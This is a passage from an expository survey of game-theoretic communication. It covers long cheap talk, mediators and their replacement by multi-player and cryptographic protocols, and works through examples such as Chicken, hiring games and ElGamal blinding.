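2. If not, a joint lottery ends the talk with probability 0.86. The decision maker then knows only that the state is extreme, and chooses 0.46.
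3. If the talk continues, the expert says whether the state is low or high, and the decision maker chooses 0.025 or 0.98.

An expert who sees a state of 0.05 would like the decision maker to choose 0.35. Answering "extreme" will probably lead to a choice of 0.46, which is closer to 0.35 than the 0.50 that follows the other answer, but it risks a choice of 0.025. The lottery's odds make the two answers equally good for this expert and for one who sees 0.96. This conversation lowers the decision maker's average squared error by only about 4%.

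Chen and colleagues studied conversations in which one of the expert's two messages, and one of the lottery's two results, always ends the talk. For biases between 1/8 and 0.35, the best such conversation improves with every added round.

### Conversations without a deadline

Players can reach some payoffs only if they set no limit on the number of rounds. Aumann and Hart published a geometric example of such a process, the "four frogs", in 1986. In the simplified version below, the belief is the probability the receiver assigns to one of the sender's two types, and a single number represents the sender's payoffs. The talk can end at only four points: belief 0.2 with payoff 3, 0.4 with 1, 0.6 with 4, and 0.8 with 2.

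| Current belief and payoff | Next step | Half the time, the talk ends at | Half the time, it continues from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 2 | Compromise | 0.4 and 1 | 0.4 and 3 |
| 0.4 and 3 | Revelation | 0.2 and 3 | 0.6 and 3 |
| 0.6 and 3 | Compromise | 0.6 and 4 | 0.6 and 2 |
| 0.6 and 2 | Revelation | 0.8 and 2 | 0.4 and 2 |

If the talk hasn't ended after all four steps, it returns to the first row. It is sure to end eventually, and the chance that it lasts more than ten steps is less than one in a thousand. But the players can't replace it with a conversation of any fixed length, because the last step of such a conversation would have to lead to two of the four end points that share a belief or a payoff, and no two of them do.

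*Equilibria with Communication in a Job Market Example* (Forges, 1990) describes a game in which an employer decides whether to hire an applicant, and for which job. The applicant's type is a taste for certain kinds of work rather than a level of ability. Some payoffs require two rounds of revelation, and others require a conversation with no deadline. Open-ended talk greatly improves the applicant's expected payoff, whatever their type. In a variant that Robert Simon published in 2002, one open-ended conversation is better on average for both players than any conversation of limited length.

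The talk in these examples always ends. Aumann and Hart's theory allows for conversations that never end, but Forges knows of no game that needs one. Timing can matter even when the sender can prove their type, and so can withhold evidence but not lie. Forges and Frédéric Koessler found a game in which every type of sender gains by talking first and showing the proof later.

Chen and colleagues write that most economists regard long cheap talk as "admirable, but knife-edge". Their results count against that view because they use the field's standard model. They also find Aumann and Hart's characterization of little practical help in that model, because finding the right dimartingales seems as hard as finding all the equilibria directly.

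### When a mediator still does better than talk

In the biased-expert model, talk does as well as the best mediator if the bias is at most 1/8. Above 1/8, a mediator does better than any conversation with a limited number of rounds, and the mediator can convey useful information for any bias below 1/2.

*The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk* (Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2023) compares mediators with open-ended talk in games where the sender knows the state and only the receiver acts. If the receiver has just two actions, a mediator can't raise either player's best payoff. Each type of sender wants one action or the other. If a mediator's advice helps the receiver at all, always doing what the sender wants helps at least as much, and the sender can say which action that is without a mediator.

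An outsider may still gain from a mediator. Suppose the state is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and both players want the action to match it. The receiver gets 1 for a match, 1/2 for choosing 0 in state 1, and nothing for choosing 1 in state 0. The outsider benefits only from that last mistake. A mediator can recommend 1 whenever the state is 1 and half the time when it is 0. The receiver follows a recommendation of 1 because state 1 is then twice as likely as state 0, so the outsider's preferred mistake occurs a quarter of the time. In plain conversation it never occurs, because a sender who knows that the state is 0 can always avoid saying anything that makes 1 seem more likely. The players would have no reason to choose this mediator over talk.

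With three actions, a mediator can help both players. Arieli and colleagues arrange the numbers 0, 1 and 2 in a circle, and the state is equally likely to be any of them. The sender gets 1 if the action equals the state, and the receiver gets 1 if the action is the next number round the circle. Without communication, each expects 1/3. A mediator can ask the sender for the state and toss a coin to decide whose favourite action to recommend, which gives each player an expected 1/2. The sender can't gain by lying, and the receiver can't gain by disobeying because the recommended action is equally likely to be either player's favourite.

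Talk always gives both players less than 1/2. To reach 1/2, every conversation would have to end with the receiver ruling out exactly one state and thinking the other two equally likely. The sender could then pretend to have seen a random state until the next message was about to rule out a state. One time in three, ruling out that state would lead to the sender's favourite action, and the sender would go ahead. Otherwise the sender would steer the talk away from ruling it out, and would still get their favourite action half the time. This yields 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, so the conversation wouldn't be an equilibrium. Arieli and colleagues leave open the general question of which games a mediator improves.

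### A mediator that makes one public announcement

Players who need more than talk may still not need a full mediator. *One-Shot Public Mediated Talk* (Lehrer and Sorin, 1997) replaces the mediator with a machine that uses no randomness and sends no private messages. Each player sends the machine a private message, and the machine uses a fixed table to convert these messages into one public announcement. An election is similar in that the votes are private and the result is public.

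One of their tables produces the best lottery for Chicken. Each driver privately picks a number from 1 to 4, all equally likely, and the machine announces A or B.

| | Column picks 1 | Column picks 2 | Column picks 3 | Column picks 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row picks 1** | A | A | A | B |
| **Row picks 2** | A | A | B | A |
| **Row picks 3** | A | B | B | B |
| **Row picks 4** | B | A | B | B |

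A driver who picked 1 or 2 swerves on A and dares on B. A driver who picked 3 or 4 does the opposite. Suppose Row picked 1. If Column picked 1 or 2, the machine announces A and both swerve. If Column picked 3, it also announces A, so Row swerves and Column dares. If Column picked 4, it announces B, so Row dares and Column swerves. The drivers therefore swerve together half the time, and each dares alone a quarter of the time.

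Every row and column of the table gives these odds, so neither driver can gain by favouring a number. After picking 1 and hearing A, Row thinks Column will swerve with probability 2/3, the same probability as after a private recommendation to swerve. Both drivers hear the same announcement, but each interprets it using a private number, so each can still expect a payoff of 21/4.

Lehrer and Sorin prove that such a table exists for every correlated equilibrium with rational probabilities. They extend the method to communication equilibria, in which the players' messages also depend on their types. The method protects against a single player deviating, but not against several deviating together.

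### The same mediator for every game

The table above is specific to one lottery, so a corrupt operator could favour one player by using a different table. *A Detail-free Mediator and the 3 Player Case* proposes a mediator that works in the same way for every two-player game and every correlated equilibrium. Because its procedure never changes, the players can check it more easily.

Vida and Azacis (2013), in *A detail-free mediator*, study a mediator of this kind for players who know all the payoffs. The players send it private messages over many rounds, and it publicly announces a fixed function of those messages. They can also talk to each other directly. This arrangement lets them reach essentially every correlated equilibrium payoff. Vida and Azacis compare the arrangement to a conversation in which people can watch each other's faces.

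Olivier Gossner and Nicolas Vieille proved in 2001 that players can't securely produce any correlation with this mediator alone. Vida and Azacis get a different result because their players can also talk directly and, more importantly, can record the private messages and reveal them later. The scheme is therefore of little use to players who can't keep reliable records.

### Private signals before the talk

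Another partial substitute for a mediator is a device that takes no input from the players. Before they talk, it sends each of them a private signal that is independent of their types. The signals can be correlated, and the players use them to decide what to say and how to interpret what they hear.

Forges proved in 1985 that when only one player has private information and only the other acts, a single message sent after the signals can replace any mediator. Her later survey illustrates this with a game by Andrés Salamanca, presented here as a hiring decision. An applicant is type A with probability 2/5 and otherwise type B, and an employer chooses one of four jobs for the applicant.

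| | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 | Job 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Applicant's payoff, either type** | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| **Employer's payoff, type A** | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **Employer's payoff, type B** | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Without communication, the employer chooses job 2 and the applicant gets a payoff of 0. The best conversation gives the applicant 2, and more rounds can't raise this because the applicant's preferences don't depend on their type. The best mediator for the applicant gives them 2.5. It assigns type A to job 3 with probability 3/4 and otherwise to job 4, and type B to job 1 or job 3 with equal probability.

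With the device's signals, the players can reach the same result using one message from the applicant, "left" or "right". The device tells the applicant either to reveal their type (type A says "right" and type B says "left") or to say "right" whatever their type. It tells the employer to answer "left" with job 1 and "right" with either job 3 or job 4.

| | Employer answers "right" with job 3 | Employer answers "right" with job 4 |
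|---|---|---|
| **Applicant is frank** | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| **Applicant always says "right"** | 1/2 | 0 |

An applicant told to be frank expects 2 from either message, since "right" is equally likely to lead to job 3 or job 4. An applicant told to say "right" knows it will lead to job 3. An employer told to answer with job 4 knows the applicant is being frank, so "right" must mean type A. An employer told to answer with job 3 who hears "right" thinks the two types are equally likely, and has no better choice than job 3. Both players are therefore willing to follow their instructions, and the device never learns the applicant's type.

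### Hiding the round that matters

The problem is harder when both players have private information and both act, because one might learn what they need and then stop cooperating. In an example from Vida and Forges, each player knows one bit, and the secret is whether the two bits differ. Each player gets 3 if both act correctly on the secret and 0 if both get it wrong. If only one is right, that player gets 6 and the other loses 2. Each player has a code that proves their bit to the other, and a liar has a one-in-four chance of guessing the code for the wrong bit.

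A mediator can collect the bits and codes. If the codes are valid, it tells both players the secret, and otherwise it gives random advice. Honest players get 3, and a liar expects only about 2.8.

A conversation with a fixed number of rounds can't do this, even if the players receive private signals first. In the last round that matters, at least one player sometimes still needs the other's message to learn the secret. The player sending that message can send nonsense instead, learn the secret from the incoming message, and sometimes be the only one who knows it.

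Vida and Forges solve the problem by having the device randomly pick which round matters and give the players codes without telling them which round it is.

1. The players exchange their types in coded form, which neither can yet interpret.
2. In every later round, each sends the other a coded recommendation and a label, with check codes that expose false messages.
3. If the labels match, that was the round that mattered. Each player decodes their own recommendation and acts on it.
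4. If the labels differ, they have learned nothing and continue. A player who catches the other cheating stops talking and punishes them in the game.

Suppose each round of the secret-sharing conversation has a 10% chance of being the one that matters, and the check codes catch almost every attempt to cheat. A player who cheats gets at most 6 if that round matters. Otherwise the other player stops and acts at random, which leaves the cheater with an average of 1.75. Cheating therefore yields at most about 2.2 on average, compared with 3 for honesty. The conversation takes about ten rounds on average but has no fixed limit.

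In a finite two-player game, the method works for every communication equilibrium that gives each type of each player strictly more than the payoff the other player could hold them down to. Every communication equilibrium gives them at least that payoff, so the theorem leaves out only those in which some type gets exactly that payoff.

Vida and Forges acknowledge that they are replacing one mediator with another. The new one gives the players more privacy because, unlike a canonical mediator, it never learns their types. The players must still trust it to draw the signals honestly and to keep each player's signal from the other.

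## Replacing the mediator by talk among three or more players

When only two people talk, both hear every message. With a third person, any two can keep a secret from the third, and players can use such secrets to do a mediator's work themselves. They have to draw a combination of actions from an agreed lottery so that each player learns only their own action and no player can bias the draw or falsify the result.

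Card players face a similar task when they deal a hand over the telephone. In *Mental Poker with Three or More Players*, Bárány and Füredi (1983) explain that two players can't deal fairly, because the messages that tell one player their hand would also reveal it to the other. Three or more players can, if every pair has a secure private line and nobody colludes. In *Fair Distribution Protocols or How the Players Replace Fortune* (1992), Bárány extended the idea from cards to other lotteries and proved that four or more players can replace a mediator by conversation alone.

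### Drawing a ticket in secret

Suppose Row and Column want to use the best lottery for Chicken. Two onlookers, Ana and Ben, own repair garages and profit from crashes, so the drivers trust neither as a mediator. The lottery has four equally likely tickets. Both drivers swerve on tickets 1 and 2, only Row dares on ticket 3, and only Column dares on ticket 4.

Column and Ben share a random number from 1 to 4. Row and Ana share a random shuffle, which turns each number into a ticket. The number and the shuffle together determine the ticket, but nobody knows both.

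Each driver must now learn their instruction from the ticket without learning which ticket it is. The steps below follow *Unmediated communication in games with (in)complete information* (Laclau, Vida and Azacis, 2024), but leave out messages that this example doesn't need. The players use four more random relabellings. In each group, one member picks the relabelling and shares it with the others.

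| Relabelling | Who knows it | 1 becomes | 2 becomes | 3 becomes | 4 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle | Row, Ana | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Row's code | Ana, Ben | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Column's code | Row, Ben | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Row's cover | Column, Ana, Ben | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Column's cover | Row, Ana, Ben | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

If the secret number is 2, the shuffle turns it into ticket 1, and both drivers should swerve. Column, who knows the number but not the shuffle, finds this out as follows:

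1. Row and Ana each send Column a table that applies the shuffle and then reverses Column's cover. It turns 2 into 4.
2. Row and Ben each send Column a table that applies Column's cover and then Column's code. It turns 4 into 2. The cover has cancelled out, so 2 is the ticket's label in Column's code.
3. Row and Ben each send Column a key, which says to dare if the label is 3 and otherwise to swerve. Column swerves.

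Row knows the shuffle but not the number, and so needs different messages:

1. Column and Ben each send Row the number, disguised by Row's cover. The 2 becomes a 3.
2. Column and Ana each send Row a table that reverses Row's cover, then applies the shuffle and Row's code. It turns 3 into 4.
3. Ana and Ben each send Row a key, which says to dare if the label is 1 and otherwise to swerve. Row swerves.

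Column can build the table in Row's second step without knowing the shuffle. Ana and Ben first send Column a table that applies Column's cover and then Row's code. Column combines this table with the one from Row and Ana, and the cover cancels out again.

Row now knows that the ticket isn't number 3, but the other three numbers are equally likely. Row therefore thinks Column will dare with probability 1/3, the same probability Row would assign if a mediator had privately advised Row to swerve.

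The method needs a finite number of equally likely tickets, so every probability in the lottery must be a rational number (a ratio of whole numbers). It cannot produce a probability of 1/√2, for example.

### Catching a liar

As in a jointly controlled lottery, no single player can bias the draw, because every ticket is equally likely if either the number or the shuffle is random.

After these first choices, every message comes from two senders, so a lone liar will contradict an honest player and the receiver will notice. In Bárány's protocol, the receiver then stops the conversation, and the players check the records of past messages to find the liar. In the game itself, they hold the liar, or a receiver who raised a false alarm, to the lowest payoff they can force.

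This makes honesty a Nash equilibrium, but the equilibrium can violate sequential rationality in two ways, which Elchanan Ben-Porath pointed out and Gerardi (2000) describes in *Unmediated Communication in Games with Complete and Incomplete Information*. First, the punishment may not be an equilibrium of the game, in which case someone would rather not carry it out. Second, a player who notices a lie may not want to report it. Suppose the agreed response to a lie by Ana is that Row swerves and Column dares. If Row catches Ana lying, reporting it leaves Row with only 2, so Row may prefer to keep quiet.

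### Making punishment unnecessary

Gerardi avoids both problems when there are at least five players. Three players send each message, and the receiver believes the majority. A single liar therefore can't change what the receiver believes, so the players don't need to report or punish lies, or keep records of the conversation.

With four players, everyone would know a message sent by three of them to the fourth, so this method needs a fifth player. Even with five, if the ticket depended on only two secrets, someone would have to know both. Gerardi therefore builds the ticket from four secrets, a number and three relabellings, so that no player knows all four.

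Laclau and colleagues found a different solution for four players, in which they hold 11 conversations in parallel, each with its own draw from the same lottery:

- In the master conversation, everyone talks to everyone.
- In six others, one for each pair, the two members of the pair never talk directly. One disguises a message with a random code and sends the code through one of the other players and the disguised message through the other. Neither carrier can read the message. Bárány and Füredi had suggested this trick for bridge, where partners might otherwise slip each other hints.
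- In the last four, one for each player, that player stays silent.

Near the end, the players simultaneously publish information that exposes any lie in the first seven conversations. If the master conversation is sound, they act on its result. Otherwise they use the first sound conversation among the six.

If all seven conversations are corrupt, the players report every message they sent or received in them. Honest players' reports never contradict each other. If the liar reports honestly, their own report exposes them. If they lie again, they contradict at least two others, because a liar who had cheated only in messages to or from Row would have left sound the conversation in which they and Row never talk directly. The players then use the conversation in which the liar stayed silent.

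The liar gains nothing, because all 11 conversations use the same lottery. But an innocent player may already know that the chosen conversation has given them a bad action, and may falsely confess, hoping for a different draw. The protocol asks the real liar to confess too. In one of the six pair conversations, the other two players handled every message between these two, and they can work out from their records who lied first.

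This protocol works for every correlated equilibrium with rational probabilities in a finite four-player game. The September 2024 version proves that the protocol is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a weaker requirement than sequential equilibrium. In a revised abstract, Azacis, Laclau and Vida (2024) report a sequential equilibrium that uses only private messages. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (Geffner and Halpern, 2023) also finds that four players are enough when only one might deviate.

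Private messages can replace a public announcement if the listeners compare what they heard. In *A Byzantine Agreement Protocol for Game Theorists*, Āzacis and Vida (2025) have the speaker send the announcement to three players, who forward it to each other. Each writes the three copies in binary and takes the majority digit in each position, which gives an answer even if all three copies differ. Whatever a player has seen, they can reasonably believe that everyone else reached the same answer. The method also removes the need for announcements in Gerardi's protocol. It works for four or more players, but no such method works for three.

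### Why three players need more help

If Row says Ana's message was "dare" and Ana says it was "swerve", Column knows one of them is lying but not which. With four players, the group can set up conversations that avoid any given pair, so a liar must contradict more than one person.

Some lies among three players don't produce a contradiction. *Correlation with Forwarding* (Chun-Ting Chen, 2023) adapts an example from Bárány in which two drivers play Chicken using the uniform lottery. A third player, here called Ana, has no action. She gets 5 from a crash, 0.1 if both drivers swerve and nothing if only one does, so her expected payoff under the lottery is 1/30.

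The drivers can't produce this lottery by talking only to each other, so they need private messages from Ana. Some of her messages must lead Row to dare, and others must lead Column to dare. If she sends one of each, each driver receives a message that looks normal, so both dare and they crash.

Three players can deal cards fairly because it is enough that they can check the deal after the game. In Chicken, a check after the players have acted would come too late. In *Correlation without Mediation* (1998), Ben-Porath has the players check during the conversation instead. As Chen describes it, they reveal all their past messages at random times, even if nobody suspects a lie. If they find a lie, they switch to a punishment. Otherwise, they start again, because the revealed messages are no longer secret.

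The punishment is a Nash equilibrium of the original game, so the players are willing to carry it out. But it deters lying only if the liar gets less from it than from the lottery. Ben-Porath requires that each player has at least two different Nash equilibrium payoffs and gets more from the lottery than in their worst equilibrium. The players can then come as close as they like to any such lottery with rational probabilities.

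In Bárány's original example, Ana gets nothing unless the drivers crash. She has nothing to lose under the lottery, so no punishment can deter her. Bárány proved that three players can't produce this lottery in a Nash equilibrium if they have a finite set of messages. Forges showed that they can with a continuum of messages, such as all the numbers between 0 and 1.

*Communication, correlation and cheap-talk in games with public information*, by Heller, Solan and Tomala, shows more generally that when all players always have the same information, three or more players can achieve any communication equilibrium payoff by talking. According to Chen, however, the conversation may never end.

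Chen's own remedy is to let players sign messages that others can forward but not forge. In the crash example, it works like this:

1. Row and Ana jointly draw Row's action. Row swerves with probability 2/3.
2. Row gives Ana two signed notes for Column, numbered in a random order that only Row and Ana know. If Row is to swerve, one note says "swerve" and the other "dare". If Row is to dare, both say "swerve".
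3. Column and Ana jointly pick a number, and Ana forwards the note with that number.

When Row is going to dare, Ana has no note that tells Column to dare, so she can't cause a crash. Row doesn't know which note Column received, and Column doesn't know what the other note said. If anyone detects a lie, the drivers toss a coin to decide which of them dares. All three players then do worse than under the lottery. Each driver gets 4.5 on average instead of 5, and Ana gets nothing instead of an expected 1/30.

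Chen extends the method to three-player games where every player has actions. The target lottery must again have rational probabilities, and must give every player a higher payoff than some mixture of Nash equilibria does.

### Players with private information

Players who don't know each other's types can also reach a mediator's outcomes by talking. Forges (1990), in *Universal Mechanisms*, constructed a single conversation scheme for every game with at least four players. If the players receive suitable correlated signals beforehand, the scheme can reproduce any outcome that any system of communication can achieve. The players can generate these signals themselves with Bárány's protocol, but this approach has the same two problems with punishments, and part of the conversation takes place before the players learn their types. Gerardi later showed that they can do all the talking after they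 learn their types.

For three or more players, Ben-Porath's *Cheap talk in games with incomplete information* again uses a punishment. The punishment must be an equilibrium of the original game in which every type of every player does worse than in the communication equilibrium the players want to reach. The players don't need to know who lied, since the punishment hurts everyone. No such punishment exists if the communication equilibrium gives some player less than every equilibrium without communication would.

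Gerardi's majority method needs no punishment here either. With five or more players, and payoffs and probabilities that are rational numbers, conversation can achieve every communication equilibrium if all combinations of types are possible. If some combinations are impossible, the equilibrium must also be one in which honest players would always want to obey the mediator.

Gerardi applies this to a decision maker who consults at least four experts and can't commit to how she will use their advice. Once she has computed the communication equilibrium that is best for her, she can reach it without a mediator by talking with the experts under the right rules.

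### Lotteries with irrational probabilities

Some correlated equilibria have irrational probabilities, which a finite set of equally likely tickets can't produce. Gerardi solves this by mixing equilibria whose probabilities are rational. Two players use a jointly controlled lottery over all the numbers between 0 and 1 to pick which of these equilibria everyone plays. If all the payoffs are rational numbers, every correlated equilibrium is such a mixture.

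Wang (2025), in *Achieving Irrational Correlated Equilibria without Mediator*, objects that the players learn which equilibrium they are in, which can change their expected payoffs. This doesn't give them a reason to disobey, since each part of the mixture is itself an equilibrium. Irrational payoffs are a more serious problem. Suppose a crash in Chicken gave each driver a payoff of 2 − √2, or about 0.59, instead of 0. In the best lottery, the probability that both drivers swerve would then be √2 − 1, and no mixture of other equilibria could produce this lottery.

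Wang's protocol for five or more players covers such cases. Three players split the lottery into lotteries with rational probabilities, which don't have to be equilibria. The other two secretly draw one of these and then an entry from it, and pass on encrypted recommendations that they can't read. Some entries are dummies that hide the lottery's structure, and the players draw again if they hit one. In Wang's small example, two entries in eight are dummies, so a draw succeeds three times in four. Wang describes the number of rounds as finite, but it has no fixed limit.

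Both methods also require players to draw and send real numbers with unlimited precision. In practice, a nearby lottery with rational probabilities often works. In the Chicken example, giving each unequal outcome probability 0.293 keeps both drivers willing to obey and lowers each driver's expected payoff by about 0.0003.

### The results compared

| Source | Players | Private types? | Solution concept | Main conditions |
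|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fair Distribution Protocols* | 4 or more | No | Nash | Rational probabilities, checkable records |
| Forges | 4 or more | Yes | Nash | Rational payoffs and probabilities, checkable records |
| *Correlation without Mediation* | 3 or more | No | Sequential, approximate | Rational probabilities, everyone gets more than in their worst Nash equilibrium |
| *Cheap talk in games with incomplete information* | 3 or more | Yes | Sequential | Rational probabilities, all type combinations possible, an equilibrium that is worse for every type |
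| Gerardi | 5 or more | Either | Sequential | Rational probabilities or a mixture of rational equilibria; with types, honest players always willing to obey |
| Chen | 3 | No | Nash | Rational probabilities, signed messages, a mixture of Nash equilibria that is worse for everyone |
| Laclau and colleagues | 4 | Either | Perfect Bayesian, later sequential | Rational probabilities; with types, honest players always willing to obey |
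| Wang | 5 or more | Either | Nash | Random real numbers |

### Private lines and side deals

All these protocols depend on private channels. Not every pair needs a direct channel, because other players can carry a message split into parts. Bárány and Füredi show that a group can deal cards fairly if and only if its network of private channels stays connected after any one player is removed. If all messages between two parts of the group had to pass through one player, that player could work out what cards each part held.

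The protocols also assume that players don't make side deals. In the four-player version of Chicken, Row knows the shuffle and Ben knows the number, so together they can identify the ticket. If Ben tells Row the number, Row can dare whenever Column is about to swerve and gain at Column's expense, just as if a corrupt mediator had leaked Column's advice. Row could pay Ben out of the gain. Every message would still match its duplicate, so the protocol's checks would not reveal the deal.

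## Cryptographic protocols and smart contracts for two players

Two drivers who only talk can't match a mediator in Chicken, because both hear and understand every message. With encryption, Row can send Column a message that Column can store, and even alter, without being able to read it. This removes the two-player limit for players with ordinary computers, but not for players with unlimited computing power, who could read the message by trying every possible key.

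Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen (2010), in *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols*, use a small game to show how limited computing power changes the outcome. Row picks a number x and announces f(x), where f is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Column wins by naming x. In ordinary game theory Column always wins, because f(x) determines x, but a player with an ordinary computer would almost never find x.

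In 2000, Dodis and colleagues used this gap to replace the mediator with secure two-party computation, which lets two parties compute a joint result while each learns only their own output. If such computation is possible, two players who exchange messages before a game can get the payoffs of any correlated equilibrium. Their strategies form a computational Nash equilibrium, meaning that both strategies run in a reasonable time and neither player can gain more than a negligible amount by switching to another such strategy. The definition must allow tiny gains because a player might guess the key.

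Ignoring a tiny chance of success is safe only if the payoff from success isn't enormous. *Pseudo-Equilibria* (2025) proposes a definition that doesn't depend on the payoffs from very unlikely events.

### Drawing from an encrypted list

General methods for secure two-party computation can handle any lottery, but Dodis and colleagues also designed a simpler protocol for this task, which they call correlated element selection. Two players share a list of pairs and must pick one pair at random, so that each learns only their own half of it.

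For the best lottery in Chicken, the list has four pairs. Both drivers swerve in two of them, only Row dares in one, and only Column dares in one. Suppose Row shuffles them into this order:

| Position | Row's half | Column's half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dare | Swerve |
| 2 | Swerve | Swerve |
| 3 | Swerve | Dare |
| 4 | Swerve | Swerve |

The protocol then continues as follows:

1. Row encrypts all eight entries separately and sends them to Column. The encryption uses fresh random numbers each time, so two entries that both mean "swerve" look unrelated.
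2. Row proves that the encrypted list is a shuffle of the agreed one, without revealing the order.
3. Column picks a position, say 2, and "blinds" Row's half by changing its encryption but not its content. Column sends the result back and proves that it came from the list.
4. Row decrypts it and reads "swerve".
5. Row reveals Column's half of every pair, in the shuffled order, with the random numbers used to encrypt them. Column repeats the encryption for position 2 to check it, and reads "swerve".

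Row knows the order but not Column's choice. Row is told to swerve in three positions, and Column dares in one of them, so a Row told to swerve thinks Column will dare with probability 1/3. Column knows the choice but not the order of Row's halves. Column is also told to swerve in three positions, and Row dares in one of them, so a Column told to swerve thinks the same about Row. Each driver is therefore as uncertain about the other's move as after a private recommendation from a mediator.

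Blinding relies on the arithmetic of encryption schemes such as ElGamal. In a toy version, every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 23. Row's secret key is 6 and the public key is 2⁶, which leaves 18. The number 2 stands for "swerve". To encrypt it, Row picks a random number, say 3, and sends the pair (2³, 2 × 18³), or (8, 3). Column picks another random number, say 4, and multiplies the two parts by 2⁴ and 18⁴, which gives (13, 12). To decrypt this, Row raises 13 to the power 6, which leaves 6, and divides 12 by it. The answer is again 2, but nothing links the new pair to the old one. Real keys have hundreds of digits, so nobody can work out the secret key from the public one by trial.

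### Why the players need proofs

Without the proof in step 2, Row could fill the list with four copies of "Row dares, Column swerves". Without the proof in step 3, Column could use Row's public key to encrypt "swerve", send that to Row instead of an entry from the list, and then dare.

These are zero-knowledge proofs or close relatives, which convince the other player that a statement is true while revealing almost nothing else. A standard proof for a shuffle has Row produce a second encrypted list by shuffling and blinding the first. Column tosses a coin and asks Row either to decrypt the second list or to show how it was made from the first. If the first list is false, Row can satisfy at most one of these requests, so each test catches the cheat at least half the time. After 40 tests, the chance of escaping is less than one in a trillion.

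In a simpler version without proofs, Column adds a secret random number to their own half, and Row decrypts the sum but learns nothing from it. Column then subtracts the random number from the sum. This works if both players follow the instructions, but Row could send back a false sum without Column noticing.

### Quitting

Row learns their advice first and could quit if it is "swerve". Cryptographers have long struggled with parties who quit after getting what they want. The problem is easier to solve here because the drivers must still play the game. If Row quits, Column dares as punishment, which leaves Row with at most 2, compared with the 14/3 Row would expect by continuing.

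Players gain nothing by quitting in other games either. Whatever the advice, a player who obeys it is making the best reply to what they expect the other player to do. A best reply to any strategy gives a player at least as much as they could get under the other player's harshest punishment.

The main objection is that the harshest punishment may also hurt the punisher. That isn't a problem in ordinary Chicken, but suppose each car carried a bomb. A driver who set one off would get −11, and a driver hit by the other's bomb would get −10. The protocol would now punish quitting with the bomb, but no driver would set it off, because every other action would give them a higher payoff. Dodis and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call such a punishment an "empty threat".

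### Threat-free equilibrium

Sequential rationality normally rules out empty threats by requiring players to choose the best action whatever has happened. Players who rely on encryption can't realistically meet this requirement. After Row announces f(x), Column's best action is to name x. For any particular x, there is a short program that prints it, but no single realistic strategy can do best after every message.

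Gradwohl and colleagues noticed that this kind of failure harms nobody who relies on the encryption, since Row is glad that Column can't find x. They therefore defined a threat-free equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium in which no player faces an empty threat. A player faces an empty threat if they would gain by departing from the plan at some point, assuming everyone then continues without empty threats. The definition works backwards from the last round because a threat is credible only if the play that follows it is also credible.

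They test the idea by adding a special message, 0, to the guessing game. If both players send 0, each gets 2, and if only one does, each gets −2. If neither does, the winner gets 1 and the loser −1. Suppose Column plans never to send 0. Row then avoids 0 as well and gets almost 1 on average. But if Row did send 0, Column would get 2 by answering with 0 and −2 by sticking to the plan. Column's plan is therefore an empty threat, and the new definition excludes it.

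Gradwohl and colleagues also give a protocol for lotteries over Nash equilibria, such as the coin toss that decides who dares. Row first sends a random bit in a digital "sealed envelope", so that Column can't read it and Row can't change it. Column then announces another random bit, and Row opens the envelope, so the players don't need to speak simultaneously. If either player quits, both play the quitter's worst Nash equilibrium, in which the quitter swerves and the other driver dares. As in Ben-Porath's protocol for three or more players, this punishment is credible because it is itself a Nash equilibrium.

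The protocol covers only lotteries over Nash equilibria for which no other lottery over the same equilibria would make both players better off. More importantly, no lottery over Nash equilibria can give both drivers more than 14/3, so the protocol can't provide the extra payoff that makes a mediator worthwhile.

### When bad advice comes with a way out

Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen (2013) showed in *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk* that this punishment lets two players reach a correlated equilibrium's payoffs without empty threats if, after every recommendation, each player expects at least as much as in their own worst Nash equilibrium. If no correlated equilibrium with those payoffs meets this condition, no protocol can deliver them.

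The best lottery for Chicken passes this test easily. A driver told to swerve expects 14/3 and a driver told to dare expects 7, while the worst Nash equilibrium gives 2. The drivers can therefore each get the 21/4 they would get with the mediator, using only threats they would carry out.

The protocol fails in other games. Suppose a game's only Nash equilibrium gives each player a payoff of 4, and a mediator's lottery gives each an average of 5. Two-thirds of the time, a player gets good advice and expects 6. Otherwise, they get bad advice and expect 3. With a mediator, following bad advice may still be the best option, because the other player has already received their own advice and will follow it. In a protocol, a player who reads bad advice would rather quit and play the equilibrium for a payoff of 4.

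Giving the dissatisfied player their advice last, when they can no longer stop the other player from getting advice, does not fix this. That player can still reveal their entire record of the conversation just before the game. The other player then knows the dissatisfied player's advice, so the correlation is useless and the players have to fall back on a Nash equilibrium. Releasing the advice to both players bit by bit fails for the same reason.

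Hubáček and colleagues describe games of this kind in which each player has four or more actions. The only Nash equilibrium is for both players to take their safe action. This pays them less than the lottery does on average, but more than they get from following its worst advice. Both players would prefer to have the mediator, but no protocol without empty threats can give them the mediator's payoffs. The result assumes that players can always keep talking after the protocol ends, and Hubáček and colleagues leave open whether a realistic restriction on such talk would help.

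Another solution is to keep the players from reading their own advice. In a cryptographically blinded game, they receive it encrypted and decide whether to follow it without reading it. A limited mediator handles the encrypted actions, and anyone can check what it does. Players who can't read bad advice can't quit because of it, so in the example they would compare the average of 5 with the fallback of 4. Lotteries that players are willing to accept in advance are called coarse correlated equilibria. They include every correlated equilibrium and often others too. In Chicken there are no others, because each driver has only two actions.

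### How much cryptography the players need

Achieving public lotteries over Nash equilibria requires only a relatively weak cryptographic assumption. Hubáček and colleagues show that players can achieve all such lotteries if and only if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist.

Two players may need more than this to match a mediator. In one version of Chicken, both drivers get 15 if they swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one dares, that driver gets 21 and the other gets 6. The best equal payoff in a correlated equilibrium is 14 each, which is achieved only by a uniform lottery over the three outcomes without a crash. Under this lottery, only a driver told to dare can infer what the other was told.

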